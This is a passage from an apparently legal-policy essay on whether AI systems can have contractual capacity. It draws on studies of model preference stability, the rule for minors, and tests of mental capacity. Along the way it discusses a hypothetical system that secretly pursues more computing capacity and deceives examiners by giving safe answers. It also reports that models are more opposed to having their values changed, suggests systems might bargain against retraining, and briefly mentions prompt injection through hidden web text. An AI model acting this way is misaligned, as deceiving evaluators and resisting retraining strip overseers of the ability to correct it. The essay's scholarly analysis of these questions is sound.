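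The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. A party that demands more than twice as much when it switches from an essay to a Reddit post is hard to bargain with, and anyone who can choose the setting can easily exploit it.

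The setting mattered more than the wording. For one Llama model, paraphrasing the questions about countries produced significant changes in 10 per cent of comparisons, while changing the task produced them in 37 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive.

Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A model writing a video script may pick whatever suits the script, as a hired scriptwriter would. If so, the results are weaker evidence against the idea that models have preferences, but an examiner would still have to find out when a model was expressing its own.

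Contracts also involve waiting, and some models choose inconsistently between sooner and later rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then swapped the order of the two options. When the later reward was one to five years away, about the length of many supply agreements, the swap often reversed the choices of several model families. Changing the scenario, for instance from an individual to the head of a household, moved some models' preference for the later reward by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

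### Choices with consequences

In most of these experiments the models only stated preferences, and their answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies do the tasks the models chose. Salib and Goldstein are among the co-authors, and their proposal is more persuasive if AI systems have preferences that people can trade on.

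In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models were more likely to pick the short version of the tedious ones, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of the creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most preferred questions written to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything.

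Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in the more capable models. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67 for the questions, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But some of the weaker models were strongly biased towards one position on the page, which produces cycles. Without those models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions and to −0.25 for a third experiment, on professional tasks such as legal or estate agents' work. The last figure could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures that include every model, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. A contract test should treat such preferences as incoherent too, though this means that some of the improvement is only the loss of position bias.

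Requiring a model to do the task it chooses is a fairly weak test of what it would give up to get what it prefers, because it must do one of the two tasks anyway. Wang and colleagues mention a more demanding test by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. Similarly, offering Claude 3 Opus a donation had changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass on its objections. These are only two experiments, but they are more relevant to contracts than any ranking of outcomes, because a contract is supposed to change behaviour through a reward.

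Anthropic tests a model's preferences before releasing it and publishes the results in a document called a system card. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 invented tasks. The best predictors of whether a model would choose a task were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and it was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more independence.

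*Model Welfare*, from the same set of notes, reports that Mythos Preview was harder to nudge than earlier models. Its stated preferences also matched readings from probes, which detect particular concepts (here, emotions) in a model's internal activity. But Trhlik and colleagues cite the same card as evidence that the model's preferences shift substantially with who asks and how. Both may be true, since a model can resist pressure within a conversation and still respond differently to different people.

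Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described the model's view of its own circumstances as stable and mildly positive. The model most often raised concerns about the integrity of its self-reports, and it often said that it could not introspect reliably. An examiner should take that remark seriously, although it is also a self-report.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments test different properties. Mazeika and colleagues' strongest results concern transitivity, while Khan and colleagues tested invariance to wording, and Trhlik and colleagues tested consistency between settings. A system could rank computing time above money whenever it wrote code, and money above computing time whenever it drafted letters. Its preferences would be transitive in each setting, but a trader who dealt with it in both could still use up its resources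 through repeated trades.

The methods also differ in how they treat inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues present the options in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always chooses the first option appears indifferent between the two. Indifference is a coherent attitude, but a system that accepts whichever option comes first lacks the kind of indifference that would protect it in a contract.

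The number of cycles also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Most models will rank a cure for a disease above a gift of 10 dollars however the question is phrased, so a list with many such contrasts will produce few cycles. Trhlik and colleagues found the most instability in close comparisons within one subject, such as human lives in different regions. Contract terms are usually close comparisons of this sort, since nobody needs to negotiate over an option that one side would obviously refuse.

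More capable models may not have more stable preferences in every respect. Larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, but the most capable model in Trhlik and colleagues' study changed its preferences the most between settings, perhaps because it was better at noticing what each setting called for. If a statute required "coherent preferences" without saying whether that meant few cycles or consistency across settings, one examiner could pass a system that another would fail. A more useful test would cover only the choices that a contract involves, in the setting where the system will negotiate.

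None of these experiments followed one working system for months, so they provide little evidence about whether a system's preferences would last until it performs a contract, which is what matters most to the other party.

### When the other party trains the preferences

Developers can change a model's preferences quite easily. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from United States census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match its choices. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In open questions, it named its most valued option 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before training, so it acted on its new preferences almost as often as on its old ones.

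Before a negotiation, a developer could train a system to prefer a certificate of thanks to a thousand hours of computing time, then offer the certificate. The system's preferences might be transitive, the same however the question is worded, and unchanged a year later. They would then pass every test of stability, because those tests do not cover how a preference was formed.

A rule that an AI system's preferences must not come from training would exclude every system. Outside influences shape people's preferences too, and a contract to buy a car is valid even if an advertisement made the buyer want it. But in many countries, a person can cancel a contract if someone obtained it by abusing a position of trust, which is called undue influence. A developer has much more power over its system than a carer has over a patient. It can change the system's preferences, run the new version a thousand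 times to see what it will accept, and adjust the training if it dislikes the answer.

This matters even if the developer does not intend to cheat. Anthropic states that it trains Claude Opus 5 towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, which is a reasonable way to make a safe assistant. But if the company negotiated with Opus 5, the model would bargain from preferences that the company had set out to create. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, writes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them. He does not claim to know what happened, and he notes that Anthropic is investigating. If he is right, the model's statement that it was content with its treatment would be poor evidence that it would refuse payment.

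Some preferences seem to have developed outside the developers' control. Wang and colleagues point out that companies hope to sell AI systems for tedious work, so they had no reason to train the systems to dislike it. This suggests the dislike is not simply what the developer wanted, although the researchers could not trace its origin because they had no access to models from before the final stages of training. A developer that found the dislike inconvenient could also try to remove it.

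A statute could require a developer to prove that its system had the same preference before the developer had any reason to change it. Exact copies of earlier versions of an AI system can be kept, so an examiner could run a version from before the negotiations and make it the same offer. This test would work less well for a preference that the developer had instilled from the start, and it would be unnecessary when the other party had no power over the system's training.

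### When an update changes the party

An AI system's preferences can also change unintentionally between promise and performance. Developers often replace and retrain their models. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that a system's goals depend on its instructions, its users' requests and its accumulated memories as well as its training. They argue that the law can influence AI systems directly only if it can identify "discrete, persistent units with stable, coherent goals". Otherwise a penalty may fall on a system that had nothing to do with the breach. They propose a registered company that AI systems run and people own.

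If the developer of the system that reported its flaws in January and February installs a new version on 1 March, the new version may have no use for the thousand hours, and the version that earned them will no longer be running. The developer could keep the old version and run it briefly to ask how to spend the payment, or the parties could agree on a purpose for it when they sign. Payment in money would also help, because money is useful for almost any goal. Even then, the old version's wishes might depend on the setting in which someone asks, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of gains and debts changed a good deal when it was writing for Reddit.

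An update causes more trouble when the system has made a long-term promise, such as to go a year without misusing its access to a company's servers. A version installed in month three may not care about the payment. The company could still withhold it after a breach, but that threat would no longer deter the system.

A system might therefore want to bargain for protection from retraining. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. That preference also varies with the setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

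### Whether contract law demands stability

People would do badly on some of these tests. Mazeika and colleagues gave models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and other sums up to five years later, and GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices tend to. Someone who discounts in this way might value a future sum by dividing it by 1 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. She prefers 1,000 dollars today to 1,200 dollars next month, which she values at 800. If both payments are delayed by a year, she values them at about 143 and 160 dollars and prefers the larger one. She will change her mind as the date approaches, but she can still make binding contracts.

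Contract law does not generally require settled preferences. A homeowner who agrees in January to sell her house in March is still bound if she changes her mind in February. The buyer hires movers and gives up his own flat because he can rely on her promise. Some consumer laws allow buyers a few days to cancel, but after that a change of mind is usually no defence.

The buyer can rely on the seller because a court has leverage over her however she feels about the garden. For a court to have the same leverage over an AI system, the system would need only one lasting preference for something the court could give it or take away. This is a much weaker requirement than coherent preferences across 500 outcomes.

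How much more a statute should require depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to protect counterparties, stable preferences matter little, because a counterparty can collect damages from a solvent system even if its preferences have changed. If the purpose is to protect the system, the statute should require invariance and transitivity, because a system without them can lose its property to anyone who words offers cleverly. If the purpose is to reduce conflict, persistence matters most, because a system that stops wanting what it buys loses its reason to protect future trade.

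### System B and System C

System B fails the invariance test when choosing between computing time and a say in its own retraining, which is the choice a contract with it would involve. It may still have firm preferences about larger matters, as the models in Trhlik and colleagues' study did, but contracts would rarely cover those.

Making System B's contracts voidable would not protect it well. It might cancel a fair contract whenever someone presented the options in a different order, and a competitor of the other party would have a reason to do this. Its developer could also train it to choose computing time every time. System B would then meet the stable-preferences criterion, but it would be hard to say that the training had given it a new interest.

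System C has steady goals and has tried for months to get computing capacity, so it has the lasting preference that a contract needs. In a deal with its developer, it also has a better claim than System D to be the source of its own choices, because the developer never intended the goals behind them. The developer chose System D's goals, so a promise from the developer to System D is close to the developer bargaining with itself, which the requirement is meant to exclude.

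An examiner might not discover any of this. Wang and colleagues expect a model's awareness that it is being tested to matter less in their experiments, because it is far from obvious which task a model "should" prefer. But System C would know which answer was safe, and it could pass by giving System D's answers in every wording and every month.

If System C told the truth instead, the developer could promise it computing time in January and retrain it in February so that it no longer wanted any. The developer might still owe the computing time, but the system that had bargained for it would be gone. To be worth anything to System C, the contract would have to limit retraining until the developer had provided the computing time, or direct that time to a purpose System C had chosen beforehand. A developer that had just learned of System C's goals would have strong safety reasons to refuse a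 limit on retraining, and it might not like the purpose System C chose.

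## The rule for minors, and whether it fits AI systems

A seventeen-year-old who has wanted the same car for a year, however it was advertised, would pass most tests of stable preferences, but she still cannot bind herself to buy it. Her capacity to contract depends only on her date of birth, not on what she wants, knows or can do. Legislators who doubt that anyone can test AI systems reliably might like a rule of that kind. Salib and Goldstein use minors to explain when AI systems should first get rights.

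### How the rule works

The American Law Institute states the rule in section 14 of its Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial but influential summary of American contract law. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a natural person can take on only voidable duties until the start of the day before her eighteenth birthday. RVCC's *Capacity*, a college textbook, explains that the one-day-early cutoff comes from the common law and that many states now use the birthday itself. Only the minor can cancel, and she does not have to give a reason. If she likes the bargain, she can hold the adult to it.

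In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), the Wisconsin Supreme Court made the seller bear the loss when a minor cancelled a purchase and the goods had lost value. James Halbman was a minor working at a service station when its manager, Michael Lemke, agreed to sell him a 1968 Oldsmobile for $1,250. Halbman paid $1,000 at once and $100 over the next five weeks, and then a rod in the engine broke. A garage repaired the engine for $637.40, but Halbman never paid the bill. In October 1973 he cancelled the purchase by letter and asked for his $1,100 back. The garage later kept the engine and transmission in place of its fee, and vandals ruined the rest of the car.

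Halbman won all of his money back. He had to return whatever he still had of the goods, but he did not have to pay for the damage. Lemke valued the damage at the amount of the repair bill, and deducting it would have left Halbman with $462.60. The court refused to deduct it, because this would have bound him to part of a bargain that the law allowed him to escape. It noted that a seller may have a claim if the minor lied or wrecked the goods on purpose. Some other states are harder on minors. Courts in Florida and New York have made them pay for depreciation, and courts in New Hampshire have made them pay for whatever benefit they got.

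Minors must pay a reasonable price for necessaries, such as food, clothing, shelter and medicine. LibreTexts' *Capacity* adds that necessaries sometimes include goods and services a minor needs to earn a living. Without this exception, shopkeepers would have a reason to refuse to sell food to minors.

A minor's power to cancel a contract ends a reasonable time after she comes of age. As an adult, she can also give up that power by ratifying the contract, either by confirming it or, as UpCounsel's *Minors and Contracts* notes, by conduct such as continuing to pay.

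Some minors are emancipated, or legally independent of their parents, often because they have married. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *Kiefer v. Fred Howe Motors, Inc* (1968), when the age of majority was 21, a car dealer argued that emancipated minors over 18 should have to keep their contracts. The court rejected this argument, remarking that a youthful marriage often indicates a lack of wisdom. Ireland, by contrast, has since 1985 given people full capacity at 18, or when they marry if that is earlier, as its Law Reform Commission had recommended.

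### Why the law uses a birthday

*Infants*, an old treatise reproduced by Chest of Books, concedes that some people under 21 make far better contracts than many people over it. It defends the age limit anyway, arguing that the law can protect children effectively only if it picks an arbitrary limit and holds to it "inexorably". The limit has also changed for reasons unrelated to contracts. Most American states lowered it from 21 to 18 or 19 in the 1970s, after a constitutional amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote.

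The judges in *Kiefer* considered three ways a legislature could loosen the rule. It could let a court approve each contract in advance, which they thought slow and expensive. It could presume that minors lack capacity but let the other side prove otherwise in a particular case, which they called "an open invitation to litigation". Or it could let a minor apply to a court once for full capacity, which they did not object to.

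An age rule spares everyone from assessing each buyer's maturity, which a seller cannot check, because a seller can check a date of birth. Using age also has advantages that are easy to overlook because all people share them. Nearly everyone's judgement improves between 8 and 18, nobody can age faster to qualify sooner, and each person has only one date of birth.

### The earliest date for capacity

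Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems rights no later than when they become moderately powerful, and suggest doing so "as soon as the AIs can beneficially use them". They write that rights can harm the person who holds them, which is why most states let children cancel their contracts. A child whose contracts were binding would probably make foolish bargains and end up worse off. They think AI systems sometimes make foolish bargains too, and cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into taking 80 per cent off an £8,000 order.

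Between the two dates, they see much to gain and little to lose. The gain would come mostly from showing stronger systems that people share the proceeds with weak ones. They add in a footnote that people might earn more by paying even a weak system than by compelling it. People would then lose no money by making the grant, but would still show that they wanted to cooperate.

The discounted order doesn't fit the analogy well, because the shop stood to lose £6,400 and the chatbot had nothing to lose. The judges in *Kiefer* gave the example of Jack, who sells his cow for beans and would have deserved to get it back if the beans had been worthless. A bad bargain would have left Jack without his cow. An AI system can make a foolish bargain in this sense only if it owns something and wants to keep it.

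A more serious difficulty is that an AI system could become dangerous before it can bargain well, because breaking into a company's servers and resisting a customer's pleas for a discount take different skills. A legislature would then have to choose between granting contract rights to a system that would use them badly and withholding them from one that already poses a threat. How likely this is depends on how well AI systems bargain.

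### AI systems as shopkeepers and negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested this in practice in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

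Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the project's second phase, describes a clear improvement after the company switched to newer models, gave the AI shopkeeper better records, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. A second AI system, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less because it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

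Customers still managed to trick the two systems. Both were ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that an American statute of 1958 forbids such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. The rule for minors exists to protect against a very similar weakness.

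An AI system working in a shop deals with many people. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) put AI systems on both sides of a simulated market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's assistant had to find, for example, a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating at the lowest price. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

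When the assistants received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results reduced performance further. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

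In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic gave each employee $100 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled for a week without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest.

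Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it for $38. People whose agents did worse mostly didn't notice. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

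Newer work examines why AI systems bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this and often made concessions in response, but did not reliably ask for something valuable in return. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. When the agents had to spell out each trade before making an offer, their individual moves looked cleverer, but the agreements were no more efficient.

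*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained to get more out of a negotiation bargained better but less honestly. When both sides were trained together, the results favoured the sellers, and total gains fell below those of untrained agents. A statute that gave capacity to systems able to protect their own interests would therefore reward developers for training that makes a system worse to deal with.

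These trials are imperfect evidence about the earliest date. Most of the models are from 2025, and later ones may bargain much better. The results also depend on the agents' instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, warns that its figures for who gained how much describe agents under one set of prompts, not a bias built into the models. Above all, the agents were bargaining for somebody else, while Salib and Goldstein's test concerns a system's own benefit. The only exception was in *Project Deal*, where an employee let her agent, Claude, buy itself a present. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, but nobody can judge whether that was a good bargain without knowing what Claude wanted them for.

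### What could stand in for age

Section 14 covers natural persons, so a legislature would have to set a separate threshold for AI systems. It could use the model's generation, since developers publish names and release dates that a seller could look up as easily as a birthday. But Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same generation, and one regularly outperformed the other. Developers also choose the names, so a company could call a small update a new generation.

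Training compute is harder to fake and almost as easy to look up, but it is a weak measure of ability, especially for bargaining. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the older GPT-4o did far better with long lists of options than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

Time in deployment seems the closest equivalent to age. But a child learns from a year of small mistakes, while a model's weights don't change unless its developer trains it further. The first *Project Vend* shopkeeper went back to offering discount codes within days, and the shop improved after people changed the model, the tools and the procedures. A system with a good memory might learn on the job, but a developer could also leave one idle for 18 months and present it as having reached the required age. If an operator copies a two-year-old system, the copy could count as two years old or brand new, depending on the legislature's purpose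 in using age.

Any of these cutoffs would be easy to apply, but they lack the link to good judgement that makes an age limit tolerable. When the law treats a sensible seventeen-year-old as a child, the error ends within a year, but a model on the wrong side of a compute cutoff stays there.

### Who would cancel, and what the deal would be worth

Halbman cancelled his contract by writing a letter. An AI system could do the same, but it would first have to realise that it had made a bad bargain, and *Project Deal* suggests that a party can easily miss this. A system that finds it hard to refuse people could also be talked into cancelling a good contract, or out of cancelling a bad one.

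If the developer held the power to cancel instead, it could use that power for its own benefit. Suppose its system orders computer chips at $100 each. If the price fell to $80 before delivery, the developer could cancel and buy elsewhere, and if the price rose, it could keep the contract. Giving the developer this power would make no sense when it is the other party to the contract, because the system would need protection from the developer. An independent guardian would avoid both problems, but reviewing a contract would often cost more than the contract was worth in a market where the median item sells for $12.

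The power to cancel a contract would also need an end date. A minor can ratify a contract once she is an adult, but a developer usually replaces a model before it reaches anything like adulthood. Unless the statute set a deadline or allowed a successor to ratify, people who bought something from the system could never be sure of keeping it.

Restitution also works poorly for AI systems. Under the Wisconsin rule, a system that bought a thousand hours of computing time, used them and cancelled would get its money back and return nothing. A system that bought a dataset could return it and keep a copy. An exception for necessaries would help sellers of computing time and electricity, which are the closest equivalents to food and shelter for an AI system. But System C has spent months trying to get more computing capacity than its developer wants it to have, and the exception would make computing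 capacity the easiest thing for it to buy.

One-sided cancellation does the most harm to deals that both sides need to trust. In Salib and Goldstein's model of a single sale, each side gets 3 if both perform, and a side that cheats gets only 2 if a court enforces the bargain. If only the system can cancel, it can wait for the person to deliver, then back out and get 5, leaving the person with nothing. A person who foresees this will not deliver first. The sale can still go ahead if the system delivers first, because the person is bound and does better by performing. Even then, the person is safe only if the system hands over something it cannot reclaim, since Halbman was able to cancel after paying most of the price.

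A developer could therefore still buy a report on a system's hidden flaws, since it would have the information before it paid. But it could not hold the system to a promise of a year's restraint, because the system could withdraw in any month.

### A shield for the stronger party

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted in *Halbman* that its rule sometimes protects a minor at an innocent seller's expense. That is easier to accept when the minor is a boy with a broken car and the seller is his boss. Much of the worry about AI systems is that they will be the stronger party. In *Project Deal*, an Opus seller got an average of $24.18 from a Haiku buyer, about 30 per cent more than the average of $18.63 from another Opus. A person bargaining with a system as able as System C could be in Haiku's position, and the rule for minors would also let the stronger side get out of the contract.

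A legislature could reverse the rule and let the human party cancel. This would protect people from systems that out-negotiate them, but it would leave AI systems where they are now, with promises that people can drop when it suits them. A cooling-off period of a few days, like those in some consumer laws, would weaken these contracts much less. It would protect a buyer who had second thoughts and leave longer deals binding on both sides.

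Neither version accounts for goals, so the rule would treat System C and System D alike if they were the same age, however age is measured.

### System A and System B

System A is like the shop chatbot in Salib and Goldstein's example, which a persistent customer can talk into a ruinous price. Treating it as a minor would protect the wrong party. System A has no money to lose, so the rule would benefit the shop, which could cancel any sofa sale it regretted. The existing rules on automated contracts are fairer to customers because they bind the shop but can release it from a mistake that the customer should have noticed. System A will also not outgrow the status of a minor, since nothing in its job would give it interests of its own.

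Chest of Books' *Who Is An Infant*, another old treatise, describes a minor who has nearly reached majority and has "ample intelligence in fact". The common law made no exception for her, which did little harm because she would soon be an adult. System B presents the opposite problem. It is recent, took a great deal of computation to train and may have been in use for months, so it would probably count as an adult under any of the substitutes for age. It would then be fully bound by its contracts, even though a trader could reverse its choices by reversing the order of the options.

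Salib and Goldstein's earliest date gives a more sensible answer, since a system whose choices are so easy to reverse cannot reliably use a contract to its own benefit. But an official could find that out only by examining System B and its choices, and the rule for minors uses age to avoid that kind of individual inquiry.

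## Tests of decision-making ability, and whether they fit AI systems

When someone doubts that an adult was able to make a decision, courts already apply a functional test, which depends on whether the person could make that particular decision and not on her age or diagnosis. Such a test might distinguish a system that can act on what it is agreeing to from System B, whose choices reverse when a trader reverses the order of the options.

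### How courts judge an adult's ability to contract

Under section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an adult with a mental illness or defect can cancel a contract if she could not reasonably understand the nature and consequences of the transaction. She can also cancel if she could not act reasonably in relation to the transaction and the other party had reason to know of her condition.

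The leading case on acting reasonably is *Ortelere v. Teachers’ Retirement Board* (1969), from New York's highest court. According to PastPaperHero's *Ortelere v. Teachers’ Ret. Bd. of the City of N.Y*, Grace Ortelere had taught in the city's public schools for over 40 years when, at 60, she became severely mentally ill and went on leave. Her husband left his job to care for her. She had earlier chosen a smaller monthly pension that kept a reserve for him if she died. In February 1965, still on leave, she switched to the largest pension payable during her lifetime, which left him nothing, and she died about two months later.

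Mrs. Ortelere had written to the pension system beforehand with precise questions about her options, so it was hard to argue that she did not understand them. Her husband's better argument was that her illness had left her unable to act sensibly on what she understood. The court adopted a rule that, as Casebriefs' *Ortelere v. Teachers’ Retirement Bd* summarises it, makes a contract voidable if mental illness prevents a person from acting reasonably and the other party had reason to know of the condition.

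In *Farnum v. Silvano*, a Massachusetts court later followed the Restatement and contrasted contracts with wills, which a person can validly make during a lucid interval. According to LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano*, a contract also requires the ability to understand the consequences and act reasonably.

The law also protects people who deal in good faith with an impaired person. Under the UNC School of Government's *Contracts*, a model instruction for North Carolina juries, the other party can still enforce the contract by proving that it had no reason to know of the incapacity, substantially performed its side, and took no unfair advantage, and that the impaired person has not returned, and cannot return, the value of what she received. English law gives them more protection. McKendrick's textbook chapter *Incapacity* explains that English courts set the contract aside only if the other party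 knew of the incapacity.

England and Wales also have a general statute on decision-making, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. It presumes that everyone can make their own decisions, according to trix's guidance for care workers, *Introduction purpose and principles of the Act*, and anyone who thinks otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities. A person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if she cannot decide it at the time because of a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Nobody may infer this merely from her age, her appearance or an unwise decision.

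To decide for herself under the Act, she must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by some means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. She counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, and she needs to retain it only briefly.

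### The four abilities in clinical practice

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient has to consent to treatment. Two American researchers, the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, worked out a model based on the case law. Okai, Owen and colleagues (2018), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, list its four abilities:

- understanding the information relevant to the decision
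- appreciating what that information means for one's own situation
- reasoning with it, by weighing the options logically
- expressing a choice

The English list does not include appreciation as a separate ability. A patient who can explain that untreated diabetes leads to blindness, but insists that the diagnosis is somebody else's, understands the information without appreciating it. The American model does not list memory.

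Clinicians can assess these abilities with a structured interview called the MacCAT-T. The interviewer tells the patient about her condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, then asks questions and scores the answers. The MacCAT-T manual gives no score below which a patient is incompetent (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024, *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*), so the interviewer still has to decide whether she is competent.

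### How far clinicians agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If two doctors agree in a share *p* of cases, and would agree in a share *e* by chance alone, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

Okai and colleagues searched the literature up to 2006 and reviewed 37 papers on psychiatric patients. The median kappa was 0.81 when raters used the same structured interview, and 0.45 when researchers compared a clinician's own opinion with a structured assessment. If each rater found 29 per cent of patients incapable, the median figure for psychiatric in-patients, they would agree 59 per cent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would then mean that they agree about 92 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 about 77 per cent.

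Averages of this kind hide disagreement about borderline patients. Marson (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*, had five experienced physicians watch the same videotaped interviews. They reached 98 per cent agreement on 16 healthy older people but 56 per cent on 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease (kappa 0.14).

Di Fazio and colleagues had five specialist doctors interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia without a structured tool and score each decision-making ability. Correlations between pairs of doctors' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.65. Some of this spread may be because each doctor used scenarios from his or her own specialty. Two structured tools agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.92. By the newer tool's cut-off, 23 of the 34 patients could not give informed consent to treatment, yet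 all 34 had consented to join the study. The researchers had assumed the patients were able to consent to the study because none had a guardian or court-appointed administrator.

The choice of cut-off alone can change many test results. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, 84 per cent of the patients fell short on at least one ability when the researchers based the cut-offs on normal scores, but only 62 per cent did when the researchers based them on expert judgement. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* found that, in ordinary practice, fewer than 15 per cent of recorded assessments reported the proper criteria.

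Examiners of AI systems would have the advantage of being able to repeat an identical interview hundreds of times, and they would probably agree about the scores. It would be harder to show that the scores measured decision-making ability, because clinicians can check a tool against healthy adults, whose ability to decide is not in doubt, but no comparable group of AI systems exists. Most candidates would probably be as hard to judge as Marson's borderline patients.

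### Who would have to prove capacity

The law presumes that an adult buying a car can make decisions, because nearly all adults can and because making them prove it would be insulting and expensive. Neither reason carries over easily to AI systems. Recent models have often bargained badly, and people who disagree about AI personhood also disagree about whether requiring proof could insult a chatbot. A presumption would also let System A make contracts until someone proved that it shouldn't be allowed to.

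A legislature could instead split the burden of proof. Before a system qualified, the law would presume that it lacked capacity, and whoever wanted it to qualify would have to prove its abilities. Afterwards, the law would presume capacity for each contract, and anyone who wanted to cancel on the system's behalf would have to prove that it had been unable to make that decision at the time. The burden would then usually fall on the side with the logs and test results rather than on a stranger who had sold the system something. A developer that did not want its system to qualify would have the same evidence and a reason to withhold it, so the examiner would need the power to demand it.

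### Impairment in a system that was never healthy

Under the English Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes their inability to decide. If a healthy man spends his savings on a racehorse because he never thinks things through, the Act gives nobody the power to decide for him.

An AI system has no brain that could become ill, and nobody has described what a healthy artificial mind would be. A legislature could treat any departure from the system's normal operation as a disturbance. This would cover damaged weights, a corrupted memory file, or text hidden on a web page that the system mistook for its operator's instructions. These are good grounds for cancelling a single contract, especially if the other party planted the text.

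A test that required a disturbance in a system's functioning would not help decide which systems qualify. System B is working normally when its choice depends on the order of the options, so the test would treat it as capable. Without the requirement, System B would fail, but any system that had overlooked a clause could then claim it had been unable to weigh it. Qualification and cancellation therefore need different rules. A statute could use ability alone to decide whether a system qualifies, but require both inability and a disturbance to cancel a contract that a qualified system had made.

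The good-faith rules need less adjustment. Suppose a system like B had qualified, and a trader sold it a dataset after noticing that it always took the first option. The trader would fail North Carolina's conditions because he had reason to know of this weakness and took unfair advantage of it. A seller who had listed the options alphabetically, charged a fair price and delivered the data might succeed, since a system that can keep a copy cannot truly return the data. A developer would rarely benefit from these rules in a deal with its own system, because it can read the system's records and so has reason to know almost everything about it.

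### Retaining the terms without a lasting memory

A language model without lasting memory holds the terms of a contract in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. While a forty-page lease is in its context, the model retains it better than most tenants do, but it loses the terms when the conversation ends. Under the English Act this loss would not count against it, because a person has to retain the information only for long enough to decide.

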